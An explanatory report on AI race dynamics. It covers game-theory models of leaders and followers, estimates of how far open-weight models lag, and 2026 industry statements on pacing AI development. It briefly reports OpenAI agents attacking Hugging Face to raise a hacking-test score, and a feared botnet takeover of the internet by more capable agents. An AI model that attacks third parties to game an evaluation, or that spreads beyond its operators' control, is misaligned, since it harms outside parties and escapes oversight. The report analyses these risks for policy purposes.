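# Safety commitments and secrecy among leading and catching-up AI developers

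## Which AI developers lead and which are catching up?

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. At any moment, a few of these companies have the best model or one close to it, and the rest need months to match it. The companies that are catching up have generally promised less about safety than the leaders, and many have published more of their technology, in several cases including the finished model. Governments care about both practices because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and nobody can recall a model once the public has copies of it.

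### The terms

A leader is a developer, such as OpenAI, whose best model is at or near the top of current capability measures. A follower, such as the Chinese company Z.ai, has competitive models that trail the leaders' and is trying to close the gap. People usually measure the lead as the number of months the follower needs to match the leader's present model. For example, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking exercises as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released its model in February 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so the lead on those exercises was four months.

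Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the parameters that determine a model's output, so anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without its maker's involvement. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. Claude Opus 4.7 is a closed model, which customers can use only through a service that Anthropic controls. Many people reserve the term "open-source" for models whose developers also share their training data and code, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that few do.

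The difference matters for safety because, as AISI explains, the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban customers, repair safeguards and withdraw the model, while users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. The same company may release both kinds. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 but keeps its best models closed. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models openly but sold Qwen3-Max only as a service. Many Chinese laboratories got their start with Meta's open Llama models, but Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026.

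A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each danger it covers, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI commits not to release a model above the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model above the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

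METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). As of December 2025, the list covered twelve companies, while twenty had signed a pledge, first made at a summit in Seoul, to publish such a policy. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but not Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai.

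### Who stands where in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, combines many test results into its Intelligence Index. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, xAI (listed as SpaceXAI), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. It revised the index later that month. On the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored 53, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48. GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 led the open-weight models, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 40 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 36.

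Google's seventh place may make it look weaker than it is. In April, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) showed Google tied for second with Anthropic, behind OpenAI. The tests changed between April and September, and part of Google's fall is probably due to the timing of each company's model releases. Google has since released a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Counting Google as a leader is safer than calling it a follower because of one ranking.

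Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a second ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its scores are older, from May 2026, but cover nearly all of the same developers.

| Developer | Country | ECI score, May 2026 | Place or score at Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | Weights of its main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 159 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 2nd | Closed |
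| Google DeepMind | US | 157 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7th | Closed |
| Anthropic | US | 156 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 1st | Closed |
| Meta | US | 155 (Muse Spark) | 3rd | Closed since Muse Spark |
| Moonshot | China | 152 (Kimi K2.6) | 5th | Open |
| Alibaba | China | 150 (Qwen 3.6 Max Preview) | 40 points | Some open, some closed |
| Z.ai | China | 150 (GLM-5.1) | 6th | Open |
| xAI | US | 147 (Grok 4, July 2025) | 4th | Closed |
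| DeepSeek | China | 146 (V3.2, December 2025) | 36 points | Open |
| Mistral | France | 135 (Medium 3, May 2025) | No score found | Some open, some closed |

The scores for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are for models that were already months old in May, and Mistral's comes from an earlier edition of the index, so all three companies look weaker here than they were. The scores are also highly uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to 167), so the order of neighbouring models in the table means little.

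Mistral is the hardest developer to place. In December 2025 its Mistral Large 3 came close to the best Chinese open models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. It was one of only two models from outside China among the top 25 open ones. But Meinhardt and colleagues also give scores from the Artificial Analysis index of the time, on which Mistral Large 3 scored 40 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 66. On that evidence, Mistral trails the Chinese followers as well as the American leaders.

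### How large is the lead?

Most estimates of how far open models trail closed ones start from dates. The lag is the time between an open model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score or higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this rule to the Artificial Analysis index in June. GLM-5.2, with 51 points, had matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 was at 60.

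Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, or 8 ECI points. Its October 2025 estimate was similar, at three months and about 7 points.

The gap in months does not quite match the gap in points. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

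Part of the explanation is that closed models improve in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score the previous November, so the lag in dates was five months. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap in points grew from about six to almost eight, but the lag in dates stayed the same. The lag in dates measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current score. It equals the time the follower will need to match the leaders' current model only if the follower keeps pace.

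AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones in hacking skills by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering. The 7-month figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it struggles to carry out long plans. It also warns against applying its results to other capabilities, and against assuming that open models will repeat the jump that two closed models,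 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the gap at five to seven months, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

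The newest estimates of the lag are longer than Epoch's four months. An October 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tests. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months in reasoning from photographs about how to assemble IKEA furniture. Neither result shows that the gap has widened since May, because neither uses the same mix of tests as the general index.

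The four-month estimate may also be too short because developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. According to the same analysis, the gap could also be overstated, because testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a poorly hosted model scores below its true ability.

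Together, the estimates suggest that the best closed models are roughly half a year ahead of the best open ones in late 2026. The gap could plausibly be as small as four months, or as large as eight on harder or more private tests. The estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, and any developer may have a better model that it has not released.

### Companies and countries

A "follower" can be a country or a company, and estimates of how far each trails often get mixed up. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, but this average exceeds the recent figure for open-weight models, partly because it includes years when China was further behind. David Sacks, the former White House AI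 czar, put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

People who dispute that number mostly disagree about what to count. Stanford's AI Index Report suggests, according to Axios, that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, responds that China still lacks the most advanced chips. Chips matter more to whether China can stay close than to how close it is today. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, thinks Chinese developers may well be keeping strong models private.

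A company can lead in its own country while trailing foreign rivals. In September, Moonshot ranked first in China but fifth in the world. Meta, by contrast, was based in the leading country but trailed two American rivals. Alibaba and DeepSeek trailed both the Americans and Chinese rivals. This matters for secrecy because a company deciding whether to publish its weights considers rivals in every country, while a government deciding whether to stop it will want to know what its own companies have that foreign ones lack. A company that leads at home but trails abroad may not have much that foreign companies lack.

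METR's list fits the idea that leaders are more careful, since all three leaders have a safety framework and five of the seven followers in the table have none. But those five are also the followers based outside the United States, and all five publish their model weights, so the list does not show whether the difference comes from a company's position, its country or its business. The first question to settle is therefore whether position explains caution. The second is how much the promises are worth, given that a company can write a framework with little effort and rewrite it when a rival gets close. The third is what the new leader would stop publishing if Moonshot or Z.ai, or China as a whole, took the lead.

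## Why would a developer's place in the race affect its caution?

Economists study races with game theory, which works out what each competitor would do if it pursued its own interests and expected its rivals to do the same. In their models of AI races, caution slows a developer down. If it tests its systems for longer or trains new ones more slowly, its rivals have a chance to catch up or pull away. In most of these models, every competitor has the same preferences, so when the follower takes more risk than the leader, the difference comes from its position in the race.

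### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60% chance that its AI causes a disaster for everyone.

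A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. At an enmity of 0.4, a team considers a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). Enmity can be high between companies that don't dislike each other, for example because the winner would take the whole market.

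Now suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's safety s and its lead in capability L. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − L, so winning is worth slightly less than s − L to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The follower has nothing to gain from undercutting the leader as long as

s − L ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ L ÷ e.

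The leader's expected payoff equals its safety level, s, so it wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. It therefore sets s to L ÷ e, the lead divided by the enmity, or to 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for teams that know one another's capabilities.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth almost 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the follower would have undercut it, because winning with a safety of almost 0.4 would have been worth almost 0.4, and letting the leader win only 0.3. Doubling the lead to 0.4 lets the leader raise its safety to 0.8, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

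Armstrong and colleagues report only the winner's safety, but the same reasoning gives the follower's, which has to be 0.2 in the first example. If it were any higher, the leader could raise its own safety and still win. The follower is therefore less cautious than the leader by exactly the size of the lead, even though both teams want the same things.

The follower never wins in this model, but the closer it is, the less cautious the leader becomes. If the follower narrows the lead from 0.2 to 0.05, the leader's safety drops from 0.4 to 0.1. More competitors make a close second place more likely. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give an average disaster risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The risk for two teams falls to 50% if they know nobody's capability, including their own.

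Lower enmity has the same effect as a longer lead. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose both teams pledge half the prize and value donated money at 60% of money they keep. Enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.31 because the loser misses out on less. As a result, a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.64.

### When the follower can still win

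A follower may have a real chance of winning, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rivalry between states, allows for this. In its model, two states gradually learn about a new technology, and in each period they can deploy it or wait. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least, so it carries the highest risk of a disaster for both. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy the technology safely, but its rival may deploy first. Each side loses 1 in a disaster and e, which is less than 1, in a defeat, so both prefer defeat to disaster.

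In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the follower is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing anyway. A disaster counts as a loss of 1, and defeat as a loss equal to the enmity. At an enmity of 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8 from waiting and 0.66 from deploying (0.1 for the possible disaster plus 0.56 for the probable defeat), so the follower deploys. At an enmity of 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 from waiting and 0.24 from deploying, so it waits. A much weaker follower, with a 2% chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, waits even at an enmity of 0.8.

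Stafford and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the full model. A follower sacrifices safety for speed if it is hostile and capable, but not if it is only moderately hostile or too weak to benefit from the risk. They expect that Britain would not do this to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

Catching up can make a hostile and capable follower safer. Once it knows as much as the leader, it can get the same performance from a version of the technology that it understands better, so it no longer needs the dangerous one. Catching up has the opposite effect on a less hostile or weaker follower, which holds back while it is behind. Once it catches up, both sides have a reason to deploy before the technology is fully safe.

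The leader sometimes reacts by deploying a riskier version itself, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. Both sides may also take more chances when the technology is safer. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both deploy the most powerful version they can build if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. At a somewhat higher risk, there is an equilibrium (a set of choices that neither side would gain by changing alone) in which the follower waits. Above about 20%, there is one in which the leader waits too.

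AI companies that trail by about half a year look more like the capable follower than the hopeless one, but it is harder to say whether they are hostile enough to gamble. The model also assumes that a single success wins the race for good. That assumption suits a decisive weapon better than a market in which companies replace their best AI models several times a year.

### Why a leader might pause while its rival races

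In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down developing capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Many people call this pacing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Their model has two firms, each of which can set its development speed anywhere from 0 to 1 at any time. Safety research advances at its own constant speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

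In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races, meaning it develops at full speed, until it catches up. The leader may race for a while too, but then it pauses, meaning it stops developing entirely, until safety research or its rival has caught up. If the leader is exactly at the safety limit, it can keep advancing at the speed of safety research instead of pausing. Once the firms are level at that limit, both advance at that speed.

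The follower has two reasons to race. First, each improvement increases its profits without adding to the danger while it is behind, because the danger depends only on the more capable model. Second, a slower follower would keep the leader waiting longer, which would make the leader less willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh therefore describe a follower that goes at full speed as part of an arrangement that keeps both firms safe.

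The benefit of pacing is easiest to see when two firms are level at the safety limit. A firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current rate of profit, are worth

1 ÷ (discount rate − profit growth + disaster risk).

In one of the paper's examples, the discount rate is 3, which means that the firms care much more about profits now than later. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with no risk, so pacing is worth 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5), or 0.40. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, but the risk keeps rising. This rising risk does as much damage to the firms' prospects as a constant risk of 0.9, which the paper calls the effective hazard. Racing is therefore worth 1 ÷ (3 + 0.9 − 1), or about 0.345, so both firms would be better off pacing.

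Even so, they may end up racing. Suppose one firm has a small lead of 0.1 and considers slowing to the speed of safety research until its rival catches up. The result depends on what the leader expects the rival to do afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh give the first and last values below, and the middle one follows from their formulas.

| What the firms do | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.345 |
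| The leader slows down until its rival catches up, then both pace | 0.370 |
| The leader slows down until its rival catches up, then both race | 0.340 |

A leader should slow down if it expects its rival to start pacing once they are level, but not if it expects the rival to keep racing. Either expectation can be correct because the rival's best choice also depends on what the leader will do, so racing and pacing are both equilibria in this example.

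The level of danger determines which equilibria exist. With the growth rates and speeds of the example, the firms cannot sustain pacing if the effective hazard is below 0.5, because each would gain by racing ahead. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace. Above 1, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because the leader gains from a short period of safety even if its rival never slows down. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But a leader whose model is already far beyond the safety limit may keep racing, because safety research would take too long to catch up.

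The two economists also assume that each firm can see how far the other has got. Pacing is harder to sustain when there is a delay between building a model and releasing it. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), looks at firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each of these firms wants to stop if and only if its rival does.

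### Where the models disagree

The models differ on how a longer lead affects the leader's caution. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead always allows the leader to be at least as safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a longer lead can make racing the better choice. With a lead of 0.1, slowing down at once is worth 0.370 if both firms pace later. With a lead of 0.5, the same formulas give only 0.337, which is less than the 0.345 from racing. Racing becomes the better choice at a lead of about 0.29.

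The two models differ because they make different assumptions about what a leader loses by giving up its lead. In the first model, a leader can give up its whole lead for safety and still win the entire prize. In the second, the leader earns profits throughout the race and loses some of them whenever its rival gets closer. The longer its lead, the more profit it gives up by letting the rival catch up, and the longer it waits for the safe period in which both firms pace themselves. A company that is far ahead may therefore have the most room to slow down but little incentive to do so.

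Researchers also disagree about how dangerous a close race is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, it is the most dangerous kind, because the leader has to cut safety to keep a nearby rival from overtaking it. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one with a gap, because in their model a follower can win by gambling and may stop gambling when it draws level. Judging whether a smaller gap between American and Chinese developers would be dangerous requires knowing how likely the follower is to win from behind and how badly it wants to win.

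It is also unclear whether greater danger slows anyone down. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it does not. In his model, the first to deploy an AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task wins nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike. Each player expects its rival to deploy anyway, so a player that waits faces the same catastrophe with no chance of winning. No level of danger therefore deters the players from deploying.

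In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger favours pacing because the leader can lower the risk by slowing down. The follower cannot create the same danger until it catches up, so the leader gains a period of safety even if the follower later overtakes it. Tan's players gain nothing comparable by waiting. Which model is more realistic depends on whether the race has a finish line. Developers now release new AI systems every few months and can change their speed between releases, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a developer that expects one breakthrough to put it permanently ahead would behave more like Tan's players.

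### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates a laboratory's reasons to hurry. He considers three identical laboratories during the "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. He asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the hazard, his measure of accumulated danger, for a laboratory to agree to wait.

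A laboratory gains 0.25% by arriving a month earlier because it gets its profits sooner, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the commercial prize, for a total of 2.75%. But each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates, so it accepts a month's delay only if the hazard would fall by three times as much, or about 8.3%. Gan attributes 0.25 points of this threshold to impatience, 0.5 to the danger that each laboratory ignores, and 7.5 to the contest for the prize. If a common rule set one pace for all three laboratories, a month's delay would need to reduce the hazard by only 0.25% to be worthwhile.

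The racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, while laboratories under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% probability. If Gan removes the contest but lets each laboratory keep ignoring most of the danger, the probability falls to 12%, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the gap in probability. If he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates, the probability falls to 33%, which leaves 39% of the gap for the contest to explain. The contest's average share across the two orders is about 65%. Its share depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other.

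These numbers describe a scenario and are not evidence about real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, and the 7.5 points are what remains after accounting for impatience and ignored danger. The result still shows that those two forces are too weak to produce such a fast race in this model.

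All the laboratories in Gan's model are level in the race, so it cannot show whether the prize influences a follower more than a leader. It does show that a laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. If one laboratory slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. If it slows only slightly, they do not respond at all in the main example. A laboratory that slows down alone gives up much of its chance of the prize for a small part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

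Laboratories partly offset safety requirements by speeding up their capability research. In Gan's model, requiring each laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The laboratories respond by raising capability research from half to three quarters of their computing power, the most the requirement allows. Sharing discoveries would reduce the risk more. If all the laboratories published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan warns that real releases come late and leave out much of the research.

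He also treats every laboratory's work as a source of danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh count only the leader's. This difference affects whether a follower can race harmlessly. If a less capable model reaches the public with weaker safeguards, as an open-weight model may, its developer adds to the danger well before catching up with the leader.

### What people do in a race game

Real people may not reason like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a simple race. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

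In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) later ran the same game with language models as players and described the payoffs in detail. Choosing Unsafe earned a player more in every round, whatever the other player did, and the player who finished ahead won a prize of 100. But the winner could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no setback.

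Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, which they searched for other patterns after the results supported neither of the two predictions registered before data collection. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

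The evidence that position affects caution is weak. The experimenters fitted two full versions of their statistical model, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). In that version, each step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter for players who had just chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, another term in the model more than cancelled this reduction. The opponent's last move was a much more reliable predictor. When players had just chosen Safe and were level, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe nearly doubled their odds of choosing Unsafe next.

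The rules of the game may also explain part of the pattern. Only winners can suffer setbacks, so a player who expects to lose has little to fear from Unsafe development. Most of the theoretical models assume instead that a disaster hurts everyone, and the experiment cannot show whether followers would be equally reckless with a shared danger. The participants were also individuals playing for modest stakes, not companies with boards, investors and regulators.

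Winners had chosen Unsafe more often, on average, than losers. Unsafe development was faster, so it helped to put them in front. A leader that looks careful today may have taken its risks earlier, and comparing developers at a single moment would miss this.

Fernández Domingos and Han cite some earlier tournament experiments that are consistent with the main finding. People often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize, though the effect varied with the rules and the participants. It is reasonable to expect some extra risk-taking from people who are behind, but the experiments do not show how much to expect from an AI company.

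### What a refusal to slow down can tell us

A follower may refuse to slow down even if it cares about safety as much as the leader does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms have the same goals and fear the same disaster, yet the one behind races while the one ahead may pause. Each would behave like the other if their positions were reversed. A follower's refusal to slow down is therefore weak evidence of how much it cares about safety.

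By the same reasoning, a leader that slows down may simply be doing what is profitable for a company in its position. A leader that races when slowing down would be more profitable gives stronger evidence of carelessness. But outsiders would find this hard to judge, because they would need to know how dangerous the company thinks its models are and what it expects its rivals to do.

The models show that position could explain the differences between real developers, but they do not prove that it does. A follower may well race because it cares less about safety, and some of the models would predict the same behaviour whether the cause was its position or its lack of concern.

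In these models, a follower would refuse to give up months of development because it might then lose the race. Testing a finished AI model for dangerous capabilities and publishing the results usually takes much less time, so the race is a weaker excuse for a company that does neither than for one that only refuses to pause.

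## What have leaders and followers said and signed about safety?

AI developers have made promises about speed and about checks, such as testing their models and letting outsiders inspect the work. Checks delay a company less than a pause does. So if a developer's place in the race explains its caution, leaders and followers should disagree more about speed than about checks.

### The leaders' call for pacing

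On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They said that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now.

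Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter from their official accounts. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes him as shaken by a security breach earlier that month, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score on a hacking test.

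Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack showed how a large group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had set. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

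Amodei thinks that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real systems, so he expects that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
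2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second would probably need an exemption from competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products. For the third, Amodei set out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

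Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman replied that he agreed on the need for pacing and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expressed support too, but it credits only Altman among the executives with a commitment of his own. The heads of all three leading companies supported pacing, but the new commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI were about checks.

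Amodei made more detailed proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development in two ways. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after building a much more capable model before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose values for those thresholds.

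He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but he called this and the company's other voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

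Anthropic, Amodei's company, tries to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei believes this works better for the leading company, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that a company can also influence its rivals from second place, as Amodei concedes. That weakens the safety case for racing to be first, especially for anyone who, like Mowshowitz, considers even Anthropic's safety practices inadequate.

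### Meta and xAI disagree

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown in a post on 15 September, three days after Amodei's first essay. He argued that each laboratory has both the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety requires it, because users will not want an AI agent that ignores their instructions and a company is liable if its system causes harm. For example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking any other laboratory to wait. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes much of the post.

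This argument works best for harms to a company's own customers, who can leave, or to people who can sue. It works less well for the attack Amodei fears, which would hurt people who had never used the product and could cause more damage than the company could pay for. The laboratories in Gan's model hurry partly because they ignore most of the danger they create. Amodei adds that self-regulation cannot be enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

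The two men are closer on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Zuckerberg said Meta had committed to using most of its computing power to serve people rather than to race towards self-improvement, and suggested that other laboratories do the same. Such a commitment would restrain the activity that worries Amodei most. But "most" could mean little more than half, and the rest could still support a large research programme.

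Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's essay but, as Outlook India notes, did not endorse any particular policy. xAI ranked fourth in September, so his reply still goes against the simple prediction that followers will oppose slowing down. Meta does not fit that prediction neatly either, because its chief scientist had signed the employees' letter seven weeks before Zuckerberg's post. The two positions are compatible, since someone may want the government to be able to slow the industry down without thinking it needs to do so now.

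### Replies from China

Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop Chinese companies from getting around the ban through smuggling or data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the essay. The state-run newspaper Global Times argued in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that American executives wanted to protect their market dominance, pointing out that their companies were still adding computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares. Those facts do not settle what the executives want, because a company willing to slow down only if its rivals did would also do these things until they reached an agreement.

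The ministry and the newspaper speak for the Chinese state. There is less evidence of what Chinese developers think. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* summarises a Nikkei Asia report in which a DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the company's V4.1 models rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. In the race models' terms, this is enmity, because he expected to be worse off if the American companies won. DeepSeek's management may not share his view.

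NDTV Profit also reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in one month, which suggests that they had little interest in slowing down. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chinese AI experts argued in December that innovation should continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation. They objected to a slower pace but not to safety work.

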